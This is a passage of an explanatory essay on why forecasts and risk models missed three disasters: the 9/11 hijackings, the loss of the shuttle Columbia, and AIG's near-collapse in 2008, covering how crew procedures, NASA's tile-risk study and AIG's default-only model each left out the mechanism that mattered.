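If hijackers did get control, crews followed a procedure called the Common Strategy, which dated from the early 1980s. Crews were not to fight or negotiate. They were to play for time, give way where necessary, land as soon as possible, and discourage passengers from heroics. The FAA had based this on past hijackings, in which longer incidents were more likely to end peacefully. The strategy assumed that "suicide wasn't in the game plan", an FAA official closely involved told the 9/11 Commission's staff, who quote the remark in *The Four Flights*.

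The military's procedures were based on the same assumption. Controllers expected the pilot to report the hijacking by radio or with a special transponder code. Fighters would then follow five miles behind the airliner and watch where it went.

Cooperating with a hijacker is sensible when he wants prisoners released, and it had probably saved lives. But it also helps a hijacker who wants to fly the plane into a building, because he needs the crew to give way and the passengers to sit still until he gets there. The hijackers of September 11 seem to have understood this. They claimed to have bombs, which were probably fake, and moved people to the back of the plane. On the first flight, one of them announced, "Nobody move. Everything will be okay." On the last, another told passengers that the plane was returning to the airport. To anyone with the standard training, it looked like an ordinary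 hijacking, and the Commission's staff found no reason why the crews should have treated it as anything else.

### Was it a failure of imagination?

The 9/11 Commission put imagination first among the four failures it identified, ahead of policy, capabilities and management. But much of the evidence against that label comes from the same chapter:

- **1994.** Algerian hijackers seized an Air France airliner. Their plan was probably to destroy it in the air above Paris, though they may have wanted to fly it into the Eiffel Tower.
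- **1995.** Police in Manila broke up a plot to bomb twelve American airliners over the Pacific. One of the plotters said that he and the ringleader, Ramzi Yousef, had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. Yousef had organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center.
- **1998.** American intelligence received uncorroborated reports of Libyans who hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, and of a plot to fly a plane full of explosives into an American city. Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists did this to Washington with a stolen Learjet. Pentagon officials told him that they could send up fighters but had no procedure for getting the president's rules of engagement.
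- **1999.** The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, warned that terrorists might use aircraft in suicide missions, according to NBC News' *9/11 panel's report critical of FAA*.

NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. Planners dropped it as unrealistic and as a distraction from the main scenario, a war in Korea.

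The FAA came closest to foreseeing the method. In 1998 and 1999 its intelligence analysts considered whether al Qaeda might fly a hijacked airliner into an American landmark. They judged this unlikely and an "option of last resort", because a suicide hijacking offered no chance to bargain for the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, the imprisoned cleric known as the Blind Sheikh. They expected a hijacking to happen abroad because they assumed the hijackers would want to bargain. A group that wants to trade hostages needs a friendly country to land in, and a plane seized over America would have to refuel on the way.

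In the spring of 2001 the FAA told airport security officials that if hijackers meant "to commit suicide in a spectacular explosion", then "a domestic hijacking would probably be preferable". This scenario had the right mechanism and the right country, and the FAA presented it at 19 of the largest American airports, including Boston, Newark and Dulles, where the hijackers boarded. The briefing also shows how an error about the mechanism can lead to other errors. The analysts expected a hijacking abroad because of what they thought the hijackers wanted, and when they considered a suicide motive instead, the likely location changed too.

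AVweb reported in *…Operational Mayhem* that after the attacks an FAA spokesperson maintained that nobody had contemplated suicide hijackers. The agency's own papers contradict this. In Aven's terms, its analysts had considered the event and judged its probability negligible. For the crews, and for the two airlines' senior operations executives, who did not know that the threat had risen that summer, a suicide hijacking was closer to an unknown known.

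One explanation for the lack of follow-up is the volume of threat reports. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The list above doesn't reflect that volume because it leaves out all the plots that never happened.

The 9/11 Commission found that American intelligence had developed a routine for avoiding surprise attacks since Pearl Harbor, but that nobody applied it to aircraft used as weapons. The routine had four steps: work out how an enemy might attack, decide what signs would reveal the plan, look for those signs, and prepare defences. An analyst who tried this would soon have noticed that the attackers needed someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet, and that flight schools were therefore worth watching. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested looking at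 flight schools. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at one in Minnesota, and CIA director George Tenet received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The arrest did not change the warnings. The FAA had also reassured airlines in 2001 that there was "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction", but this was weak evidence because nobody had decided what would count as an indication.

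People imagined the mechanism and did not act on it, so "failure of imagination" is a poor name for most of what went wrong. The Commission partly concedes this by calling the possibility "imaginable, and imagined", and its real complaint is that no office was responsible for turning a scenario into precautions. Imagination did fall short on scale, since none of the scenarios the Commission lists had several airliners flying into buildings on one morning.

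Taking precautions would not have required certainty about the mechanism either. Stronger cockpit doors and a proper search of the passengers selected by the computer would have hindered hijackers of any kind. Crew training was the exception, because it had to be based on an assumption about what hijackers wanted.

### When an adversary chooses the mechanism

Unlike a natural hazard, al Qaeda looked for weaknesses in the defences against it. Two of its operatives had orders to study airport security on a trip to Kuala Lumpur, and trainees analysed airline schedules to find flights that would be in the air at the same time (the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 16*). Other operatives took surveillance flights inside the United States. They could also read about the weaknesses of American checkpoints in published government audits and in the press. The Commission's staff believe that the hijackers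 wanted a plan that would work at any checkpoint, rather than one that relied on a careless screener. All nineteen hijackers passed through security.

The evidence that al Qaeda exploited gaps in the defenses is stronger for the details of the plot than for the basic idea. Short knives, calming announcements and domestic flights fit the gaps so well that coincidence is hard to believe. It is less clear that al Qaeda chose to crash airliners because nobody was guarding against it. The group's leaders had other reasons to like the idea, and it was hard to carry out because they had to find pilots willing to die. An adversary is limited to the mechanisms it can manage, but among those it has good reason to prefer one that the defenders have dismissed.

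Forecasters should therefore read the past differently when an adversary is involved. Chlorine reacts the same way whatever chemists expect, so a long record of measurements is a fair guide to its behaviour. A record of attacks partly reflects the defences of the time. Ten years without an attack might mean that the checkpoints worked, or that nobody capable had yet tried to beat them. And when analysts call a method a last resort and their agency does not defend against it, the method becomes more attractive to attackers, so a low estimate of the risk can help to raise it.

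### Flight 93

The attackers' advantage depended on secrecy and was gone before the morning ended. United Airlines Flight 93 left Newark at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late. The first plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 and the second at 9:03. The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes* describes how slowly official warnings spread. United's first warning came at 9:19, when a dispatcher, on his own initiative, began messaging his flights to beware of cockpit intrusion. The message reached Flight 93 at 9:24, and the puzzled captain asked the dispatcher to confirm it. The hijackers attacked at 9:28.

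The passengers learned faster. Held at the back of the plane, they phoned families and colleagues, and in at least five of the calls they discussed the attacks in New York. According to one caller, they took a vote. At 9:57 they rushed the cockpit. The hijacker at the controls rolled and pitched the plane to throw them off their feet. After several minutes, when the passengers were apparently seconds from breaking in, the hijackers crashed the plane about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, where the target was the Capitol or the White House.

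The passengers on United 93 abandoned two decades of official advice to cooperate with hijackers within half an hour of the takeover. They were lucky that their flight took off late, which gave them time to hear the news from New York, and that they faced four hijackers rather than the five on each of the other planes. Suspicion alone had not been enough on the earlier flights. On United 175, one passenger guessed that the hijackers meant to fly into a building, and another told his mother that people were thinking of storming the cockpit, but the plane hit the South Tower within minutes. On American 77, at least one passenger knew about New York before the plane reached the Pentagon, but there is no report of a revolt.

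Airline pilots soon drew the same conclusion as the passengers of Flight 93. FlightGlobal reported them as saying that passengers, whom crews had been trained to keep in their seats, must now be the last line of defence against suicidal terrorists.

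## The loss of the space shuttle Columbia, 2003

NASA had a published risk model for part of the space shuttle, whereas most of the warnings about al Qaeda gave no probabilities. In December 1990 two researchers sent the agency a report on the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. They estimated how likely tile damage was to destroy a shuttle on any one flight, and identified foam falling off the fuel tank as one source of that damage. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because foam from the tank had broken part of its heat shield, a carbon panel on the front edge of the left wing. The researchers had studied only the tiles, so their estimate did not include damage to these panels.

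A shuttle crew travelled in the *orbiter*, a winged craft that rode into space on the side of a huge external tank. The tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and about two tonnes of foam kept them cold and stopped ice from forming on the outside. On the way down, the air around the orbiter became hot enough to melt its aluminium skin. More than 20,000 tiles shielded much of the surface. NASA protected the hottest areas, the nose and the leading edges of the wings, with panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a composite of carbon fibres set in carbon.

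### How the tile study worked

In 1988, two years after the shuttle Challenger broke apart during launch, NASA offered Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, the chance to study part of the shuttle. She chose the heat-shield tiles over the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure had destroyed Challenger. According to *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality* (Ruvinsky, 2003), she expected NASA to study the O-rings exhaustively anyway, and she wanted to find the cause of the next disaster.

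She and a graduate student, Paul Fischbeck, worked from the records of the first 33 flights. As they explain in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994), they divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for the tiles in each:

1. A tile comes off, because debris hits it or because its bond is poor.
2. Neighbouring tiles follow, and the gap grows.
3. Heat burns through the aluminium skin beneath a gap of that size.
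4. The burn-through destroys something the orbiter needs, such as its hydraulic lines.

Multiplying the four gives the chance of losing the orbiter through that zone, and adding up the zones gives the risk from all the tiles:

P(loss) ≈ Σ P(tile off) × P(gap grows) × P(burn-through, given the gap) × P(critical failure, given burn-through)

Paté-Cornell recounts in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that she and Fischbeck laid maps of debris damage from all 33 flights on top of each other and saw a pattern of hits under the right wing. A fuel line ran along that side of the tank, and small pieces of foam had come loose at its attachment points. Technicians at Kennedy Space Center in Florida told her that during maintenance they had found a few tiles that were barely stuck on. Such tiles could pass the standard pull test and still come off when debris hit them. At least one technician,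 pressed for time, had been spitting into the glue to make it set faster.

The study put the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, roughly 10% of the total risk from all causes. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the tile risk, so a tile in this critical group carried on average about 32 times as much risk as one outside it. Some of the critical tiles were outside the hottest areas, because heat was only one of the factors that made losing a tile dangerous. NASA inspected only a tenth of the tiles in detail before each flight, and the study showed inspectors where to begin.

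Columbia's last flight was the shuttle program's 113th. If the chance of losing an orbiter to tile failure is 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of losing one within 113 flights is about 11%. Paté-Cornell told Ruvinsky that the study was a risk analysis, not a prediction.

NASA apparently thought the estimate was too high and asked a contractor to redo it. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of weakly bonded tiles. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. Then two more came off, and the estimate rose back to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell argues, convincingly, that lost tiles were the wrong thing to count because there were too few of them to support any estimate.

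### Two decades of falling foam

NASA's rules prohibited foam loss of the kind that destroyed Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes a requirement that "no debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank", apart from normal wear caused by heat. The orbiter's designers assumed that only tiny pieces would hit it. They required the tiles and carbon panels to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a paper clip falling off a desk.

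Foam fell off the external tank from the first flight in 1981. It left an average of about 30 marks more than an inch across in the orbiter's tiles on each mission, according to *External tank experts recount two decades of debris shedding* (Harwood, 2003). Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, wedges of foam over the fittings that held the front of the orbiter to the tank. *Warning Signals* (Government Executive, 2004) lists six losses of bipod ramp foam before Columbia's last flight. NASA dismissed the one in June 1992 as an "accepted risk" and failed to notice those of October 1992 and October 1994. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of Atlantis's booster rockets, but managers did not class it as an "in-flight anomaly", the label for problems that had to be addressed before the next launch. NASA began a study, but it was not due until mid-February 2003, two weeks after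 Columbia was lost (Los Angeles Times, 2003).

NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem because every orbiter that foam had hit had landed safely, and the strikes had mostly meant extra tile repairs between flights. The board found that with each safe landing, engineers and managers grew more inclined to treat foam loss as inevitable and either harmless or acceptable. Graham Warwick reported that Sally Ride, a former astronaut who sat on the board, saw "echoes" of Challenger in this. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had also found damaged seals on boosters from flights that ended safely.

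NASA's division of work made the problem harder to see. Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the tank and Kennedy managed the tiles. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, write that nobody linked the tank's insulation to tile damage until a chemical analysis of the cavity left by a missing tile.

The safe landings were weaker evidence than they looked. Thousands of small dents in tiles show that small pieces of foam rarely do serious harm to tiles, but they are little evidence of what a large piece would do to a carbon panel. NASA knew of six cases in which a large piece had come off the bipod area, all harmless. At the usual 95% level, that record is compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 39% each time.

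### The strike and the impact test

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of the left bipod ramp broke off. According to the board's findings, published by Spaceflight Now, it hit the leading edge of the left wing near carbon panels 6 to 9 at about 775 feet per second (850 kilometres an hour). The board estimated that the piece weighed about three-quarters of a kilogram. At that speed, it carried more than two million times the energy the designers had allowed for.

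Cameras recorded the strike, and engineers assessed it while Columbia was in orbit. The slides by Boeing (2003), a NASA contractor, cover the carbon panels, which were the component that had been damaged. Data on ice impacts suggested that the panels could withstand strikes at angles up to at least 15 degrees. Foam is softer than ice, so the engineers concluded that the highest reported angle, 21 degrees, was not a problem. The rest of their analysis was mainly about tiles. FlightGlobal reported that NASA decided any tile damage was "within the family" of earlier strikes and did not threaten the flight.

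On February 1, hot gas entered the wing through the damaged leading edge and melted the structure inside. Columbia broke up over Texas, and all seven astronauts died.

Even then, many people doubted that foam could have done it. Mike Mullane, an astronaut whose own shuttle had landed safely in 1988 with a few hundred damaged tiles, told reporters that he could imagine foam "gouging a couple of tiles" but found it hard to believe it could do worse (Taipei Times, 2003). The board settled the question by using a gas gun at a laboratory in San Antonio to fire blocks of foam at carbon panels from other orbiters. In June a shot cracked panel 6. On July 7 a block with about the estimated weight and speed of the foam that hit Columbia punched a hole roughly 40 centimetres across in panel 8, where the wreckage suggested the breach had been.

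### Tiles and the heat shield

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck were right about much of the accident. Foam came off the tank during launch and damaged the heat shield, the crew flew normally for two weeks, and heat burned into the orbiter on re-entry. They were also right about the scale of the harm, since their model covered the loss of the vehicle and everyone aboard. They gave a rate but no date, so their timing can't be checked.

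The component that failed was outside the scope of the prediction. Paté-Cornell says she generally did not look into reinforced carbon-carbon. The predicted location was also wrong. Fischbeck told the Taipei Times that the most vulnerable areas were the undersides of both wings near the fuselage and the area below the crew compartment, and that debris was slightly more likely to hit the right wing than the left. A tile has to come off before heat can get in, whereas a carbon panel can break. This difference would have changed the precautions, because anyone who had expected a broken panel would have tested one before 2003 by firing foam at it.

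Readers could easily take the tile study for a study of the whole heat shield. The summary of the 1994 paper gives its purpose as setting priorities in managing "the heat shield". Paté-Cornell and Dillon attribute 10% of the shuttle's risk to the black tiles on its underside, but a few lines later write that 15% of the tiles cause 85% of the accident risk from the thermal protection system, which included the carbon panels. A reader could reasonably have concluded that somebody had examined the panels and found little to worry about.

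A risk analysis of the whole shuttle, which a contractor completed for NASA in 1995, used the tile study and had the same gap. To save resources, the analysts left out some components that they assumed added negligible risk. They also left out some outside causes of accidents, such as small meteoroids piercing anything other than the tiles. They estimated the total risk at between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230 per flight. The actual record after Columbia was two losses in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57. The estimate was somewhat optimistic but of the right order of magnitude, even though the tile study behind part of it did not cover the component that failed.

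In the first weeks after the accident, the study got more credit than it deserved, because the heat had entered through the wing's leading edge rather than through the tiles. The Taipei Times described the study's warning as "the very scenario that may have brought down Columbia". Carnegie Mellon News' *Professor's Study Focused on Space Shuttle Tiles* noted that the temperature had jumped in the left wheel well, an area the researchers had marked as critical, which seemed to confirm the forecast.

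### Would acting on the study have saved Columbia?

NASA acted on some of the report. Kennedy Space Center ran special tests on the most critical tiles and raised the technicians' wages. Paté-Cornell heard that Marshall Space Flight Center had reinforced the foam on the tank, but that Johnson Space Center in Houston, which set the maintenance procedures, had decided to change nothing (*Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster*, Stanford Magazine, 2003). NASA then lost the report and asked her for a copy the day after the accident.

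The study's two main recommendations were that NASA inspect the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforce the insulation on the tank and boosters that could come off and hit those tiles. The researchers calculated that such improvements could cut the tile risk by about 70%. Because the tiles accounted for a tenth of the total risk, that would have cut the total by about 7%.

The foam that struck Columbia broke a carbon panel, so better tile bonds would not have helped. Paté-Cornell told Stanford Magazine that well-bonded tiles would have withstood the foam, and she may have been right about the tiles.

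Keeping the foam on the tank was a general measure that would have protected both the tiles and the carbon. It is the best reason to think the study could have prevented the accident, but the debris maps pointed to the fuel line on the right side, so engineers who followed them might have fixed the foam there without changing the left bipod ramp. It was also unclear how to make the ramps safe. Workers sprayed on much of that foam and shaped it by hand, and the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said that the defects were "inherent in the process" (The Washington Times (2003)). NASA eventually removed the ramps and used heaters to keep ice off the fittings. Columbia would probably have survived if the study had led managers to make that change in the 1990s, but the recommendation did not require it.

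Paté-Cornell also regretted that astronauts had no way to repair gaps in the heat shield in orbit. A kit for mending tiles would not have closed a hole that size in a carbon panel. But a crew equipped to mend tiles also needs a way to look for damage, and finding the hole might have been enough to save Columbia's crew. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing three times during the flight, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that if NASA had discovered the damage early enough, a rescue by Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible. After the accident, NASA introduced inspection, repair and plans for crew rescue. Teri Hamlin of NASA still put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 85 per mission, using a risk model that included these measures.

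The redesigned tank was ready in 2005. Tests indicated that any foam it shed would almost certainly be too small to do critical damage to the carbon panels, according to Spaceflight Now's *Defining the debris threat* (2005). But Harwood (2005) reported in *Tank foam remains threat to shuttle in worst-case* that a piece coming off at the worst moment and hitting a sensitive area could still do catastrophic damage to the tiles. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had modelled this kind of accident in 1990.

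## AIG and the financial crisis of 2008

American International Group (AIG), once the world's largest insurer by stock market value, had a risk model that estimated how likely the debts it insured were to default. AIG nearly went bankrupt in September 2008 because its trading partners demanded cash, which they were entitled to do before any default. The model did not cover these demands, just as NASA's tile study did not cover the part of the shuttle that failed.

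The wider crisis began in the American housing market, where prices peaked in 2006. By mid-2007, defaults on *subprime* mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records) had ruined some hedge funds and mortgage lenders. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, rescued AIG. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, put AIG's 2008 loss at $99.3 billion and the government help eventually available to it at $182.3 billion.

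### The warnings

The warning that came closest to AIG's fate was about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. The investor Warren Buffett called them "financial weapons of mass destruction" in his 2002 letter to the shareholders of Berkshire Hathaway, the insurance and investment company he ran. He described how they could destroy a company:

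1. A rating agency downgrades the company, perhaps for reasons that have nothing to do with derivatives.
2. Many derivatives contracts then oblige the company to hand over collateral, usually cash, to its trading partners at once.
3. Finding that much cash leaves the company short of money, which may cause further downgrades.
4. The downgrades and the demands for cash feed each other until the company collapses.

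Buffett expected the trouble to spread because a few large dealers held much of the risk and traded heavily with one another. The Federal Reserve protected sound banks from the failure of weak ones, but no central bank had that job for insurers or derivatives dealers. He also distrusted the values companies assigned to rarely traded contracts. He had some experience with these contracts because Berkshire had bought an insurer that owned a derivatives dealer. Berkshire failed to sell the dealer, and after ten months of closing it down still had 14,384 contracts open. Buffett did not mention mortgages or AIG, and he gave no date.

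In contrast to Buffett, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought derivatives had made it less likely that losses in some markets would set off a financial crisis, according to The Seattle Times' *Derivatives divide financial sages Greenspan, Buffet* (2003). Rowe, in *A buffetting for derivatives*, granted that Buffett's remarks contained some hard truths but blamed his "extreme conclusions" on limited knowledge.

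In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan 2005) at a conference in honour of Greenspan. The paper argued that people who manage other people's money, including those at insurance companies, gain more from high returns than they lose from low ones, which gives them a reason to take *tail risks*. These pay steadily in most years and very occasionally cause a huge loss. His example was selling guarantees against default, where the seller collects premiums and looks skilful until somebody defaults. Rajan also worried that banks had come to depend on the same markets they were supposed to supply with cash in a crisis. He thought these changes might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

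Kohn (2005), in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, replied for the Federal Reserve. He said his view of the paper was very much influenced by what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", which relied on private interest and technological change.

Many people were worried about house prices before the crisis. The economists Karl Case and Robert Shiller wrote in 2006 that virtually every newspaper and news magazine in America had announced the bursting of a housing bubble. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office quotes them, and adds that the FBI had warned of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud as early as 2004. According to The New York Times' *In Modeling Risk, the Human Factor Was Left Out*, four Federal Reserve economists found that Wall Street analysts had correctly modeled how much harm a fall of 10 or 20% in house prices would do, but had apparently thought such a fall very unlikely.

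### The dollar crisis that economists expected

Many economists were worried instead about America's current account deficit, roughly the gap between what the country spent abroad and what it earned there. In 2005 the deficit reached $805 billion, or 6.5% of economic output. Foreigners covered the gap by buying American assets. Economists feared that these investors would one day lose confidence and sell. The dollar would then fall fast, interest rates would jump, and the world would go into recession.

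Lamdany and Wagner, who led the IMF's inquiry into its own record, found in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) that for much of the period from 2004 to 2007 the Fund had warned its members about a disorderly fall of the dollar but not about the risks that led to the crisis. Some economists had doubted the danger to the dollar at the time. *Global imbalances* argued that the fears looked exaggerated, because no industrial country that kept inflation under control had ever suffered a disorderly fall in its currency. Rajan himself expected the dollar to weaken over time, and told reporters in April 2006 that "any economist worth his salt" would agree (Dawn).

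When the crisis came, investors treated the dollar as a safe haven, and interest rates around the world fell to new lows.

IMF staff said nothing about the decline in American mortgage lending standards until the crisis had started. In April 2006, shortly before house prices peaked, they wrote that few borrowers had defaulted in the past and that lenders had spread the risk by selling their loans on, so a slower housing market would probably do little harm to financial firms. One of the Fund's regular publications did mention several of the relevant risks, but only in general terms and with no estimate of their size. A chart of the concerns that staff raised at confidential board briefings between 2004 and 2008 has fifteen entries for oil prices and one for credit derivatives. Rajan's speech had no effect on the Fund's work programme. Most of the staff who offered Lamdany and Wagner an explanation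 said that colleagues had considered his scenario improbable. Some said that others at the IMF did not want him to take the lead on financial matters.

The forecast of a dollar crisis was only slightly better than a lucky guess. Many analysts think foreign money helped inflate American asset prices, so the deficit probably did contribute to the crisis, though not in the way forecast. A team of IMF experts also studied how a dollar crisis would affect financial firms and outlined a systemic crisis, but nobody followed up on their work.

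The IMF's advice was worse than the forecast it was based on. It recommended that the United States reduce its budget deficit and continue with financial innovation, which would attract foreign capital. Attracting capital makes sense for a country that fears investors will leave, but many of the innovations were ways of repackaging mortgages, so the IMF was encouraging more of the products that were about to fail.

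### What AIG had insured

A bank can combine thousands of mortgages and sell bonds that pay investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments. A *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO, repeats the process with a pool of such bonds, often the riskier ones. It divides the pool's income into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, then the one above it, and so on. If the pool is worth $100 million and the top tranche has a claim on $70 million of it, the pool must lose more than $30 million before the top tranche loses anything. Bankers called this top tranche *super-senior* because it ranked above tranches that already had the highest credit rating.

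The arrangement is safe if the bonds in the pool fail independently, but much less safe if house prices fall nationwide, because many of the bonds then fail together.

A *credit default swap* works much like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and if the bond defaults, the seller pays the difference between the bond's face value and what it is still worth. A unit called AIG Financial Products sold these swaps, relying on its parent company's excellent credit rating. At the end of 2007 it had sold them on $527 billion of debt. Swaps on $379 billion of that debt mainly helped European banks meet capital rules, and AIG reported a loss of only about 0.1% on them in 2008. Another $78 billion of swaps covered CDOs with mixed contents, many of which held mortgage bonds. These swaps were 15% of the total but caused 98% of the losses on swaps in 2007.

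AIG Financial Products saw some of the danger and decided near the end of 2005 to stop adding to its real estate risk. But it completed the deals already under way, and the managers of some of the CDOs could replace old mortgages with new ones, including the especially bad loans of 2006 and 2007. The decision also didn't change the terms of the swaps it had already sold.

### How the collateral calls worked

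Under most of those terms, AIG owed cash as soon as the market value of an insured asset fell far enough, even if the asset was still making every payment. The buyer held the cash as security and would return it if the asset recovered. The permitted fall, or *threshold*, varied. It was 4% for the investment bank Goldman Sachs and 8% for the French bank Société Générale, as long as AIG kept a high credit rating, and zero for the British bank RBS. The usual calculation is:

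collateral due = fall in value − threshold (or nothing, if the fall is smaller than the threshold)

Suppose AIG has insured an asset with a face value of $100 million, and the threshold is 4%. All figures are in millions of dollars:

| Week | Market value | Total collateral due | New cash due that week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 70 | 26 | 20 |
| 4 (a downgrade removes the threshold) | 70 | 30 | 4 |

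On $20 billion of similar assets, AIG would have to post $4 billion in collateral in the third week, even though nobody has missed a payment. If the assets eventually pay in full, AIG would get all its collateral back and lose nothing on the insurance, but it would still need the $4 billion that week. In the fourth week, it would owe more collateral although the price has not changed.

Goldman made its first demand on July 27, 2007. A Goldman employee recorded it in an email that day, *$2bn margin call with AIG Financial Products* (Ash, 2010). Goldman wanted $1.81 billion, whereas AIG's own valuation came to $64 million. The figures could differ this much because the assets hardly ever traded and so had no market price to consult, a problem Buffett had also warned about.

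Goldman Sachs later said that its valuations were more conservative than those of other institutions. Star-Bulletin's *Quiet conflict with Goldman helped push AIG to precipice* (2010) reported that Goldman's figures were often below those of other dealers, and quoted a former employee of both companies who wondered whether Goldman had an incentive to ask for too much. AIG executives also feared that Goldman could influence the market valuations on which its demands were based (Truthout). Prices kept falling for another year, which favours Goldman's valuations over AIG's but doesn't settle whether Goldman's demands helped to push prices down.

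McDonald and Paulson give the totals for the last months, here in billions of dollars:

| Date in 2008 | Demanded so far | Handed over so far | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 30 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| September 12 | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| September 15 | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| September 16 | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

The jump in collateral demands between September 12 and 15 is the second step in Buffett's list. All three big rating agencies downgraded AIG on September 15, and the demands rose by $8.6 billion. Société Générale accounted for $5.5 billion of the increase because its threshold for demanding collateral depended on AIG's rating.

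### What the model left out

AIG Financial Products checked its deals with a model by Gary Gorton, a finance professor who consulted for the unit. Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, told the official inquiry into the crisis that the model showed whether a deal was sound and helped to set the *attachment point*, the level of losses at which AIG would have to start paying (Cassano (2010)). According to Forster (2010), another executive at the unit, the memos to AIG's credit committee listed every bond in the CDO with its type and rating, the size of the layers beneath AIG's, and the results from Gorton's model. This information helps to answer whether the debt will be repaid, but it doesn't show how much cash AIG would need if prices fell.

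AIG knew that its model did not measure the risk of collateral calls or write-downs, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The Fall of AIG*. Salmon's *How AIG Failed* concludes from the same report that nobody at AIG had ever asked Gorton to look at anything except defaults. The model may have estimated default risk well. But like the ozone models that covered only reactions between gases, it left out a process, and more data on defaults could not have made up for that.

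Estimating only defaults makes sense for an ordinary insurer, which pays when a loss occurs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission notes that insurance rules prohibited AIG's competitors in this business from paying out before an actual loss. AIG, however, had agreed to post collateral when prices fell, and it still made no provision for falling prices.

Citigroup, one of America's largest banks, made a similar mistake. Some CDOs raised money by selling short-term debt, which they had to sell again every few days or weeks, and Citigroup promised to buy the debt if other investors stopped doing so. The committee that approved these promises considered how likely the underlying assets were to default, but not what would happen if the whole market for the debt closed. That market closed in 2007, and Citigroup had to take all the debt onto its books.

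### The run on securities lending

AIG had made a second large bet on real estate in a different part of the company. Its life insurance subsidiaries owned many corporate bonds, and AIG lent these to banks and brokers, usually for a month at a time. Borrowers left cash with AIG as security and got it back when they returned the bonds. In the meantime, AIG invested the cash and kept most of the profit after paying the borrowers a fee.

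Lenders of securities usually put the cash they receive as collateral into short-term investments that they can sell quickly, but AIG put much of it into long-term ones. At the end of 2007, 65% of the money was in assets that depended directly or indirectly on house prices and mortgage defaults. A survey of other lenders found an average of 33% in broadly similar assets. AIG's securities lending programme grew from less than $30 billion at the end of 2003 to $88.4 billion in the third quarter of 2007. Its purchases of real estate investments accelerated after 2005, while AIG Financial Products was trying to stop taking on more of the same risk.

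As long as borrowers renewed their loans each month, AIG didn't have to sell anything. If many of them wanted their money back at once, AIG would have to sell mortgage bonds that few people wanted. A bank has the same weakness, because it promises depositors their money on demand but lends most of it for long terms. A depositor who suspects trouble does best to withdraw before the others do.

AIG's borrowers had less to fear than depositors, because they could have kept the bonds they had borrowed if AIG went bankrupt. But for 42% of the securities, it was unclear how state insurance law would apply in a bankruptcy, and borrowers wanted to avoid a lawsuit. By 2008 AIG was paying such high fees to keep borrowers that it lost money on the loans. It had to return $5.2 billion on September 15. Between September 12 and the end of the month, borrowers asked for $24 billion back.

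### Was AIG only short of cash?

AIG's executives argued that the investments were fundamentally sound. Cassano called the insured CDOs "money good", meaning that they would eventually pay in full, whatever their market price. If he was right, AIG was a healthy company that nearly failed because of a temporary shortage of cash.

McDonald and Paulson tested the claim by following the assets for six years. As part of the rescue, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had set up two companies to take the assets off AIG's hands. One bought most of the CDOs that AIG had insured, and the other bought the remaining mortgage bonds from the lending programme. McDonald and Paulson worked out how much of the original face value had been written off by different dates:

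| | At the purchase, late 2008 | By October 2014 | Share of securities with write-downs by 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insured CDOs | 0% | 12.0% | 59% |
| Lending investments | 0.04% | 5.1% | 36% |

Defaults on the debt AIG insured had little to do with the disaster. By the time of the rescue, AIG had posted $22.4 billion in collateral, though no losses had yet been recorded on that debt. The lack of losses made the debt look safer than it was, because AIG had insured the top layer, which is the last to take losses. By 2014 the debt had taken losses, with about a third of the principal still outstanding, so McDonald and Paulson reject the claim that it was "money good", or certain to be repaid in full.

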